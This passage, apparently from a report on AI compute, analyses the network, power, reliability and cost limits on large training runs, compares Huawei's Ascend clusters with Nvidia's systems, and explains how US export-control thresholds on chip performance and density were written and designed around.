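For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that efficient scaling ends at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. Beyond that, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. For mixture-of-experts models, the limit was 7 × 10²⁸. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations would need about 6.5 million H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation.

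More chips can still speed up a run that is short of bandwidth, though they do so less efficiently. Delays impose an absolute limit. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes a GPU about 4.5 microseconds, and exchanging the result takes a similar time, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for both. The limit then follows in a few steps:

1. A model with 100 layers needs at least 400 multiplications in a row for each training step, two per layer in each direction. They take 3.6 milliseconds.
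2. Ninety days have room for about 2.2 billion such steps.
3. At 4 million tokens a step, the model can train on 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens.
4. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
5. At six operations per parameter per token, the run takes about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

On these assumptions, no number of chips could complete a larger run in 90 days. A larger batch lets the model train on more tokens, which also allows more parameters, so the limit depends on the square of the batch size:

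**largest run ∝ (batch size × training time ÷ (layers × delay))²**

Both estimates therefore depend heavily on how fast batches can grow. The baseline assumption is that the critical batch size rises with the sixth root of training compute. If it rises with the cube root instead, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had reported, efficient scaling continues to 3 × 10³³ operations, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that rather optimistic. Later measurements by Bergsma and colleagues point to a growth rate in between. At 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so the critical batch size would grow with the fourth root of compute.

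Recent models also have different shapes. Marin's batch is 11.5 times the 4 million tokens in the calculation above, and the model has only 48 layers. Together, these differences raise the delay limit about 580-fold. The full formula also divides by a model's sparsity, which is about 23 for Marin because only 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters are active. The limit is still about 25 times higher, above 5 × 10³² operations.

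Better networks can also raise the limit of efficient scaling. In the simulations, linking any number of H100s at NVLink speed raised the limit for dense models to 4 × 10²⁹ operations. Cutting all delays tenfold alone raised it to 10²⁹, and doing both raised it to 5 × 10³¹. Today's groups of 72 or more chips are a partial step towards linking any number at that speed, but their chips also do arithmetic faster and so need more data per second.

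### Failures and the cost of saving progress

If each chip fails independently, a cluster with ten times as many chips has a failure ten times as often:

**time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips**

Meta's Llama 3 training run had an unplanned stop about every three hours on 16,384 chips, or about one for every six chip-years. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 1.5 million chips would have one about every two minutes.

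Saving a checkpoint limits the damage, but it takes time. If developers save too rarely, each failure destroys more work, because the chips have to redo everything since the last checkpoint. On average, that is half of the interval between two checkpoints. The best interval between checkpoints is approximately √(2 × time to save × time between failures). With that interval:

**share of time lost ≈ √(2 × time to save ÷ time between failures) + time to restart ÷ time between failures**

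Suppose a save takes 30 seconds, a restart takes three minutes and a failure occurs every three hours. The best interval between saves is about 13 minutes, and the cluster loses 9% of its time. With ten times as many chips, it loses about 40%. Cutting the save to one second would reduce that to about 21%, most of it spent restarting.

A Google DeepMind team simulated larger clusters in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), assuming one failure per chip per year, a much higher rate than Meta's. If every failure stopped the whole job, a cluster of 150,000 chips spent 72% of its time on useful work, and a cluster of 1.2 million chips spent 27%. Letting the job continue without the affected chips raised those figures to 88% and 58%.

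### Power, sites and money

The largest known AI data centre by computing power is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which Epoch AI put at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. It expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Entering these figures in the formula for a training run, with 90 days at 40% utilisation and FP16 arithmetic, shows how they compare with the network limits:

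| Limit | Operations in one run |
|---|---|
| All of Colossus 2 | 4.6 × 10²⁷ |
| All of Hyperion in January 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Utilisation falls (2024 baseline, dense model) | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Delays make the run impossible (2024 baseline) | 2 × 10³¹ |

A developer confined to one site would therefore run out of chips before reaching either network limit. The site figures are upper bounds on what one job could use, because Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them, and because owners also use some of their chips for experiments and serving users.

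Electricity is a major limit on a site's computing power. Epoch AI finds that since 2024 the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt at the record sites grows by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

Under current plans, power at the largest AI site will grow more slowly over the next two years than the trend. Epoch AI estimates that the chips and other computing equipment at New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, can draw 1,037 megawatts, the most at any site. Those at Colossus 2 can draw 946 megawatts. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That is 2.2 times the current record in about a year and a half, while the trend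 of doubling every ten months would give 3.5 times. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a new project has little time to overtake Fairwater by then.

Much larger sites are hard to supply with power. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months, and even the highest-capacity transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, according to Epoch AI. Utilities also hesitate to build lines and power stations for a single customer that might go bankrupt.

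Money becomes an obstacle at a similar scale. At the 2024 rental price of $3.50 per H100 per hour, a run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations at 40% utilisation would cost about $50 billion. A run of 10³⁰ operations would cost over a trillion dollars, so cost may stop growth well before delays do.

### Training across sites

If one site cannot get enough power, a developer can split a training run across several. Epoch AI worked through a 10-gigawatt example with 23 sites across the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. Together they would hold about 3.7 million GPUs and perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in about 100 days. Each site would process part of every batch, and the sites would then combine their gradients over 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre.

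With a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, the run needs 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Sending gradients for the model's 72 trillion parameters takes about 190 milliseconds more if each link carries 6 quadrillion bits a second, 30 times the capacity of the MAREA transatlantic cable. Exchanging gradients would lengthen the run by at most 5%, even if none of the exchange overlapped with the arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

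The example depends on the very large batch. With DeepSeek-V3's batch of 63 million tokens, each step would last only 0.27 seconds, and the same exchange would take about 80% as long as the arithmetic. Epoch AI also assumes that engineers have solved the coordination problems inside each site. However, the run is larger than the 2 × 10²⁸ operations at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall. Still, the basic method already works on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

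Ordinary internet connections are far too slow to exchange data at every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 million bits a second.

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, reduces the traffic by making exchanges rare. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps and then sends out the total change in its parameters. A second optimiser updates a shared model, using the average of these changes as a gradient, and every site continues training from that model. Developers can cut the traffic further by rounding the changes to 4 bits, or by sending different parts of the model at different times while training continues.

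The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the method is not equivalent to ordinary training. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that DiLoCo could match or beat ordinary training with less than a hundredth of the communication, but that results worsen as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI calculates from the same experiments that going from one copy to eight lowers quality as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that trend held up to 10,000 copies, DiLoCo would need six times the compute of centralised training.

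Early tests mostly compared loss, and *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) pointed out that researchers had seldom checked how well the models performed after fine-tuning. The Google DeepMind team has since compared benchmark scores for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once in eight independent groups. Ordinary training produced average scores of 70.1 on text and 58.7 on vision, compared with 69.8 and 58.8 for training in groups. The two methods also performed about equally well for larger models, with up to 9 billion parameters.

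Google's version also handles failures and slow chips better, because the groups never wait for one another. In the simulation of 1.2 million chips, eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single job. The groups can also use different generations of chips. In a test with two types of TPU, waiting for the slowest group would have reduced useful time by 16%. Google's version avoided this loss without lowering the scores.

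As of May 2026, the largest published run of this kind was Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that volunteers trained over the internet. It used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), and *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes it as broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 4 (2025) took about 1,000 times as much compute.

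Internet runs may be small for reasons other than bandwidth. In *Agora* (2026), each contributor held part of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the speed depended on delays and GPU type. Slow links should matter less for larger models, because doubling a layer's width doubles the data passed between contributors but quadruples the arithmetic. Epoch AI expects the main difficulty to be gathering enough chips. It found that internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and thought the networks could grow another 30 to 3,000 times. It did not expect them to catch up with the leading developers this decade.

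### Why reinforcement learning and serving divide more easily

Pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, is difficult to spread across separate machines because every example in a batch must contribute to the same update before the next step can begin. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts don't depend on each other, so thousands of separate machines can generate them.

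The machines that generate attempts also send back very little data. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes at 4 bytes per token, while a full set of 16-bit gradients for a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. The machines need new parameters from time to time, but they can keep working with a version that is two to five updates old while they download the next one. INTELLECT-2, a project by Prime Intellect, trained a model of that size over the internet using more than 800 nodes. The nodes generating attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

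The work of serving users is even easier to divide, because the parameters stay the same. Each group of chips can hold a complete copy of the model and answer its own users. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) describes these groups as generally independent, with their number depending on factors such as demand and the response time users expect. An operator can therefore place them wherever electricity is available, without fast links between sites.

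Adding machines produces more answers or attempts but doesn't shorten each one, because the model still writes one token at a time. At 40 tokens a second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 42 minutes on any number of machines. If an update has to wait for that attempt, Amdahl's law again limits how much extra machines can speed it up.

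## Testing the idea: Huawei's clusters

The Chinese company Huawei comes closest to a real-world test of whether networking many chips together can replace smaller transistors. US restrictions keep it from using the newest process nodes, so it builds very large systems out of slower chips. In September 2025 the company said it would meet long-term demand for computing with the process nodes "practically available to the Chinese mainland" (Huawei, 2025). Xu (2025), its rotating chairman, predicted in his keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the mainland would lag in process nodes for a relatively long time.

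Huawei's clusters are an imperfect test because TSMC made most of the dies in the first large system. That system's performance is good evidence about design and networking on an older process, but weak evidence about what Chinese factories can make.

### Five times as many chips

That first system, CloudMatrix 384, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one tightly linked group, which Huawei calls a SuperPoD. When it came out in 2025, its main competitor was Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200s. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives these figures, with speeds for dense 16-bit arithmetic:

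| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3× |
| Speed per chip (10¹² operations a second) | 2,500 | 780 | 0.31× |
| Speed of the system (10¹⁵ operations a second) | 180 | 300 | 1.7× |
| Memory | 13.8 TB | 49.2 TB | 3.6× |
| Memory bandwidth | 576 TB/s | 1,229 TB/s | 2.1× |
| Power of the system | 145 kW | 559 kW | 3.9× |

Huawei's system uses 5.3 times as many chips as Nvidia's, each about a third as fast, so it is 1.7 times as fast overall. Dividing the power ratio by the speed ratio shows that it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), an analysis for SemiAnalysis, estimates 4.1 times the power and 2.5 times the energy per operation. A reasonable middle figure for energy per operation is about 2.4 times Nvidia's.

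The older process explains only part of the gap between the chips. Each chip has two dies, so a B200 die is 3.2 times as fast as a 910C die. Huawei's 7-nanometre process is about one generation behind the B200's. If a generation doubles both the number of transistors and the speed, which is a generous assumption, the process explains a factor of 2. The remaining factor of 1.6 would come from Nvidia's design and its larger dies.

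Huawei's network needs far more optical parts than Nvidia's, because the 384 chips fill 12 racks and copper cables can't reach between them all. Four more racks hold switches. The system has 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 for every AI chip, while Nvidia links the GPUs in its rack with copper. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia designed a similar optical system for 256 H100s in 2022, but dropped it because it cost too much, used too much power and was too unreliable.

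The extra electricity is cheap compared with the computing power. At Nvidia's efficiency, a system of the same speed would draw about 242 kilowatts, so Huawei's draws 317 kilowatts more. Over a year at full power, the difference is about 2,800 megawatt-hours, which costs about $156,000 at $56 per megawatt-hour, the price Tom's Hardware gives for some Chinese regions. Renting enough H100s to match the system's computing power for a year would cost more than $9 million at the 2024 price of $3.50 an hour each.

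### Measured speed

In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Zuo, Lin and colleagues from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese AI company, measured how fast the system runs DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. They used 96 chips to read users' prompts and 160 to write the answers, and compared the results with published figures for Nvidia chips.

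| Per chip | Ascend 910C | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts (tokens a second) | 5,655 | 6,288 | 0.90 |
| Writing answers (tokens a second) | 1,943 | 2,172 | 0.89 |
| 8-bit peak (10¹² operations a second) | about 1,500 | 1,979 | 0.76 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.2 | about 3.35 | 0.95 |

The 910C comes closer to the H100 in these tests than its peak speed would suggest. When reading prompts, which depends mainly on arithmetic, the 910C does 18% more work than the H100 per unit of peak speed. Zuo and colleagues report a similar advantage in writing answers, but that work depends mostly on memory. The 910C has 95% of the H100's memory bandwidth and writes 89% as many tokens, so its memory bandwidth explains this result better than greater efficiency does.

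The two chips also ran under different conditions. In the writing test, each 910C handled 96 requests at once, while each H100 handled 128 and took slightly longer per token. Both results assume that a technique for guessing the next token succeeds 70% of the time. The H100 dates from 2022, so although the 910C nearly matches it, the 910C is still well behind the B200.

The evidence for the network is stronger. Sending data between chips in different servers, rather than within one, lowers bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay. Zuo and colleagues also tried computing on one part of a batch while sending data for another. This made the system only 6 to 9% faster at writing answers, compared with a 35% gain that developers had reported on H100 clusters. The gain was smaller because Huawei's chips already spent less time waiting for data.

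The 910C has no FP8 circuits, so the team converted the model to INT8, with little loss of accuracy. The converted model scored 83.91 on MMLU-Pro, against 83.82 for DeepSeek's own online service, and the two were about equally accurate across 16 tests.

The switches limit the size of such a group. Each second-layer switch chip has 48 ports and needs one for each eight-chip server, so this layout cannot exceed 48 × 8 = 384 AI chips. A larger group needs switches with more ports or a different layout.

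### Announced, shown and delivered

Huawei's announcements describe much larger systems than the ones it has delivered:

| System | AI chips | FP8 peak (10¹⁸ operations a second) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 (Ascend 910C) | 384 | no FP8 | Over 1,000 delivered by September 2026 |
| Atlas 950, full size | 8,192 | 8 | Announced in 2025 for late 2026 |
| Atlas 950, as displayed | 1,024 | 1 | Shown in July 2026 |
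| Atlas 960, original plan | 15,488 | 30 | Announced in 2025 for late 2027 |
| Ascend 960 system, new version | 4,096 | 8 | Announced in September 2026 for late 2027 |

Deliveries of the 910C systems have grown quickly. Xu counted more than 300 in September 2025, and a year later TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reported more than 1,000. One thousand systems contain 384,000 chips and have the computing power of about 300,000 H100s. Together they would provide about a fifth of the computing power at Colossus 2, xAI's site in Memphis.

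The status of the Ascend 950 is less clear. TechNode reports that systems built with it have entered commercial use. But according to 芯智讯's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026), Xu told journalists at the same September conference that systems with the 950DT, the version for training and for writing answers, were still in testing. He expected large-scale supply to begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A limited number of 950PRs, the version for reading prompts, were already on the market. The report of commercial use therefore doesn't prove that any customer has a full machine of 8,192 chips.

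董 (2026) reports in *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布* that the machine Huawei displayed in July had an eighth as many chips. 董 also attributes the 1,000 deliveries to the 950, but Xu himself said they were 384-chip systems with the 910C. Huawei is also installing and testing a cluster of 256,000 cards, which would join many SuperPoDs.

Huawei moved up its schedule for the Ascend 960 chips but announced a smaller system than it had planned. The 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early, and the 960PR in the third quarter. 董 reports that an air-cooled system will go on sale in the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled one in the fourth. The new system has 4,096 chips, and both its chip count and its speed are about a quarter of what Huawei planned in 2025. It matches the speed of the full Atlas 950 with half as many chips, because each chip is twice as fast.

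Huawei's plans for whole clusters have changed less. In 2025 it promised over a million Ascend 960s in one cluster. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) puts the latest version at 512,000 chips, and *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (财经网, 2026) reports that a different network layout could extend it to a million. These figures are the most chips the network design could connect, and Huawei would still have to make them.

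Huawei also plans to cut the power used by optical links. The new system uses 5,500 modules, each close to the chip it serves, in place of 48,000 ordinary transceivers. The company says this saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per AI chip. Each module carries 7.2 trillion bits a second, so the total capacity is about the same as 48,000 transceivers carrying 800 billion bits a second each.

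### Chips that fall further behind

The Ascend 950 has a lower 8-bit peak than the 910C, at 1,000 trillion operations a second compared with about 1,500 trillion. Xu expected the full Atlas 950 to train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system, but it has 21 times as many chips. By Huawei's figures, then, each 950DT trains models at about 80% of the speed of the 910C it replaces. One possible reason is that Huawei can no longer count on dies from TSMC.

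The new chip does have other advantages. It supports FP8 and FP4, with a peak of 2,000 trillion operations a second in FP4, and it can exchange data with other chips 2.5 times as fast as the 910C.

Nvidia's chips improved much more over the same period:

| Huawei chip | 8-bit speed | Nvidia chip | 8-bit speed | Huawei's as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 1.5 | B200 | 5 | 30% |
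| Ascend 950DT | 1 | Rubin | 17.5 | 6% |
| Ascend 960DT (2027) | 2 | Rubin | 17.5 | 11% |

Speeds are in 10¹⁵ operations a second. The comparison flatters Rubin, whose 16-bit speed is only about 1.6 times the B200's.

Huawei can still build a faster system than Nvidia's by networking many more chips together. A full Atlas 950 would have 6.5 times the FP8 speed of a Vera Rubin rack, but it would need 8,192 chips, while the rack has 72. The 1,024-chip version is only about four fifths as fast as that rack.

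Huawei is also trying to improve the chip itself. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) mentions a new technique, LogicFolding, meant to do this without the best manufacturing equipment. Huawei plans to double chip speed with the Ascend 960 and again with the 970 in 2028, and those chips will be a better test of what such methods can achieve.

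### Training on Ascend chips

Huawei expects larger groups to help most with training. It says communication takes more than 40% of training time in a cluster of eight-chip servers. 财经网 reports a Huawei simulation of 100,000 chips in which groups of about 4,000 raised utilisation by a factor of 2.75. But 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*, quotes another executive at the same event who said utilisation would rise from 20% to 35%, a factor of only 1.75.

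A short calculation shows how much these claims demand. If communication takes a share c of the time, removing all of it makes training faster by:

**speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − c)**

If c is 40%, the speed-up is 1.67. A speed-up of 1.75 would require communication to take 43% of the time and then disappear completely, and 2.75 would require 64%. So even the lower claim is optimistic unless communication takes well over 40% of the time. The speed-up also depends on the starting point. Meta reached 41% utilisation with eight-chip servers when it trained Llama 3, although it used far fewer chips and a dense model, which is easier to divide.

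Even at low utilisation, Huawei's customers together have enough chips for a large training run. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 30% utilisation would take about 143 CloudMatrix systems, or about a seventh of those delivered. These systems would contain 55,000 chips and draw 80 megawatts. But a developer would have to gather them in one cluster, and Huawei's first 300 systems went to more than 20 customers.

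Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE is the clearest example of a large model trained on Ascend. It has 718 billion parameters, with 39 billion active for each token, and both figures are slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3's. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained the model on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% utilisation. This shows that the hardware and software can support training at that scale, though leading models have since grown. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, said in September 2026 that models had reached 5 trillion parameters. He expected six or seven Chinese labs to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters within two years.

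Other leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still train largely on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips more for running finished models, according to The Straits Times. ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) cites analysts who say training in China often relies on US chips. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, to run its models rather than train them. Together, those chips would equal about 9,100 Rubin GPUs in peak FP8 performance.

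Software was one reason developers stayed with Nvidia. Liao said it had been the first obstacle, because researchers had learned to program with Nvidia's tools, but that the gap had shrunk greatly over the previous 18 months. Xu called the results of training tests on the 950DT quite good and predicted that many models would train on it from 2027. Both men are describing their own company's product, so published training runs by other developers would be more convincing.

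### Chips, memory and electricity

Clustering makes a system faster by using more chips, so it makes a shortage of chips worse. Huawei needs 3.2 Ascend 910Cs to match one B200 in 16-bit arithmetic. These contain more than six large dies, compared with two in the B200, and about 26 stacks of high-bandwidth memory.

Foreign suppliers provided most of these parts. Patel and colleagues estimate that TSMC made 2.9 million dies for Huawei, enough for 800,000 of the older, single-die Ascend 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Huawei obtained the dies despite US sanctions by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. It also stockpiled 13 million memory stacks, mostly from Samsung, before the United States banned their sale to China.

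At eight stacks per chip, the stockpile would be enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Together they would have the computing power of 1.3 million H100s, less than Colossus 2 has today. Chinese buyers could get some more stacks because the ban did not cover memory already packaged with a processor. One supply chain attached the stacks to a cheap chip with weak solder, and buyers could remove the stacks after delivery.

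Once these supplies run out, Huawei will depend on Chinese factories. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, was due to have capacity for nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2025. The number of AI chips these wafers provide depends on the yield, which is the share of dies that work. A wafer with room for 80 dies of the size Huawei needs would provide 40 two-die chips if every die worked, but only 10 at a yield of 25%. At that yield, a million chips would take 100,000 wafers.

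That is only two months of SMIC's estimated capacity, so even with a poor yield, the wafer supply alone might not limit Huawei to its present output. But Huawei can't use all of that capacity, because SMIC also makes phone chips and supplies other AI companies. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's column in 钛媒体, puts Huawei's share of the advanced capacity at 43% in 2026, though this is weak evidence.

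Memory may be the tighter limit. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues thought CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, was a year away from producing high-bandwidth memory in reasonable volume. Huawei has designed its own memory for the Ascend 950 but has disclosed little about how it is made. On the 950DT, this memory holds 144 GB and supplies 4 trillion bytes a second, about a fifth of Rubin's bandwidth. Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply.

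Xu said Huawei could not meet demand even within China. He expected the supply of AI hardware to catch up with demand around 2029 worldwide, and perhaps later in China. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

Electricity is a smaller problem, at least nationally. Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of silicon but has ample power, since it has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. Power can still limit a single site. Liao said that the electricity supply to one data-centre campus was one reason for planning clusters of about 200,000 chips. At the 910C system's 1.46 kilowatts per chip, 256,000 chips would draw about 370 megawatts.

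### Is the gap closing?

Estimates of Chinese output differ partly because some count chips and others count computing power. According to figures 董 cites from the research firm IDC, Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million AI accelerator cards within China in 2025, and Chinese companies shipped about 1.65 million, including 812,000 from Huawei. If every Huawei card had been a 910C, together they would have had the computing power of about 640,000 H100s. The true figure is probably lower, because some would have been older, slower chips. Xu said in September 2026 that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China by Huawei's count, but conceded that data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect.

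Huawei's share is far smaller when the comparison includes all of Nvidia's production and accounts for chip speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that puts Chinese output at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025, falling to 2.2% in 2027. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by their speed and conclude that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict its most important ways of growing.

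Other analysts see the gap closing. Charlie Chan of the bank Morgan Stanley wrote that "the effective gap is narrowing" because of chips with several dies, advanced packaging, optical networks, and hardware and software designed together. Measurements of CloudMatrix 384 support part of this view, since they show that a good network lets slow chips work together with little loss.

Chan and the pessimistic estimates can both be right, because Chan is judging how well complete systems perform, while the estimates add up all the computing power each company can make. Huawei's fall from 5.3% to 2.2% of Nvidia's output in two years means only that Nvidia's annual growth factor is about 1.55 times Huawei's. Huawei's share would fall by that much even if its output doubled every year, provided Nvidia's grew 3.1-fold each year. Total output matters more for estimating how much compute China can assemble,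 because a better network can raise the utilisation of Huawei's chips but cannot add to their number.

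## Writing a limit on single chips

The US restrictions that shaped Huawei's clusters began as a limit on individual chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, introduced the limit in October 2022. It has rewritten the limit several times since, partly because companies designed chips to stay just below it. Exporting a chip above the limit requires a licence, which BIS has normally refused for China. At different times, BIS has based its rules on a chip's speed, the bandwidth of its links, its speed per unit of area, its memory and the process node used to make it.

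### Speed and links

BIS measures speed as total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = peak dense operations per second, in trillions × bits per number**

If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest result among them. The A100, Nvidia's leading chip until 2022, performs 312 trillion FP16 operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

Under the 2022 rule, as Del Sozzo and colleagues summarise it, a chip needed a licence only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links could carry at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. The A100 was 4% above the TPP threshold, and its links ran at exactly 600 GB/s. A designer could avoid the rule by bringing either figure below its threshold.

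Nvidia kept the A100's arithmetic speed, slowed its links to 400 GB/s and sold the chip in China as the A800. It then made the H800 from the H100 by cutting the links from 900 to 400 GB/s and reducing FP64 speed, which matters little for AI. The H800's TPP was 15,832, more than three times the threshold.

Slower links reduce training speed by much less than those figures suggest. In the earlier example of 1,024 H200s training a 100-billion-parameter model, links running at 450 GB/s in each direction left the chips waiting for tensor-parallel traffic for 0.8 seconds of each 5.5-second step. At the H800's 200 GB/s, they would wait 1.8 seconds and the step would take 6.5 seconds. Cutting link speed by more than half would therefore lengthen the run by about 18%, and a buyer could make up most of the lost time by using about a fifth more chips.

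### A training run designed around slow links

Engineers can reduce the loss further by changing the model and the way they divide it across chips. DeepSeek did this in 2024 when it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training because it puts the heaviest traffic on the links that Nvidia had slowed. Instead, DeepSeek divided the model by layers and by experts. Each token uses eight of 256 experts, which could have been on eight different servers, but DeepSeek limited each token to four servers. It sent the token across the network once to each server, then over the faster links inside the server to the right chips. DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 multiprocessors to manage the traffic, so the others could keep computing while data moved.

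The main training run took about 2.66 million chip-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. That is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate of six per active parameter per token, or about 35% of what the chips could have done at their dense FP16 peak. Meta reported 41% for Llama 3, a dense model trained on H100s with full-speed links. DeepSeek also did much of its arithmetic in FP8, and it used only about 17% of the chips' FP8 peak. The slow links probably reduced its utilisation, but DeepSeek still trained a leading model.

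Del Sozzo and colleagues cite the run as an example of a company countering restrictions with innovation. It also shows that a gap in a rule can matter long after regulators close it. BIS stopped new sales of the H800 in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released the model, but the chips already in China stayed in use.

### Speed per square millimetre

The October 2023 rule dropped the link test, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia had designed its chips for China around that test. Officials said the new rule would cover the A800 and the H800, according to Export Compliance Daily.

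With a TPP threshold alone, a buyer who could not get one fast chip could still order several slower ones and connect them. BIS therefore added a second test, performance density:

**performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres**

BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* says only that the purpose is to "preempt future workarounds". Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* quotes a fuller explanation. BIS wanted to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would be as powerful as the restricted ones.

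The A100's die measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is 6.0. BIS set the main threshold just below that, at 5.92. If Nvidia had divided the A100 into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664 and an area of 275 square millimetres. Each chip's density would still have been 6.0, so it would have needed a licence.

BIS also created a lighter control for slower or less dense chips. For some of these, an exporter could notify BIS, which would decide within 25 days whether the sale needed a licence. The thresholds for data-centre chips are:

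| TPP | Lighter control starts at a density of | Full control starts at a density of |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | no control | no control |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 | 5.92 |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 | 5.92 |
| 4,800 or more | – | any density |

In practice, a chip with a single die can escape both controls only if its TPP is below 2,400. At 2,400, its density would have to be below 1.6, which would require a die larger than 1,500 square millimetres. A lithography machine can print at most 858 square millimetres in one exposure. Adding a cheap die made with an older process to the package would not lower the calculated density, because BIS counts only the area of dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processes.

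Nvidia then designed three more chips for China, and each falls just short of a threshold:

| Chip | FP16 speed (10¹² operations a second) | TPP | Die area | Density | Just below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 295 mm² | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 mm² | 3.1 | density of 3.2 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 and density of 3.2 |

The density test made these chips wasteful to produce. The H20 has a die as large as the H100's but does about a seventh as much arithmetic, so matching one H100 with H20s takes nearly seven times as much advanced silicon.

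That protection does not apply to very small chips. A quarter of an A100 would have a TPP of 1,248, below 1,600, so an exporter could sell it at any density. Ten L2s can do about as much arithmetic as one H200. They would be a poor substitute in training because the L2 has slow memory and no NVLink, but another company could make a small chip with better memory and links and stay under the thresholds. A lower TPP floor would close this gap, but the rule would then cover many more ordinary chips. CSET notes that the 2023 rule already applied to some gaming chips and slower data-centre chips that developers do not need for leading AI models.

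### A stricter limit on links

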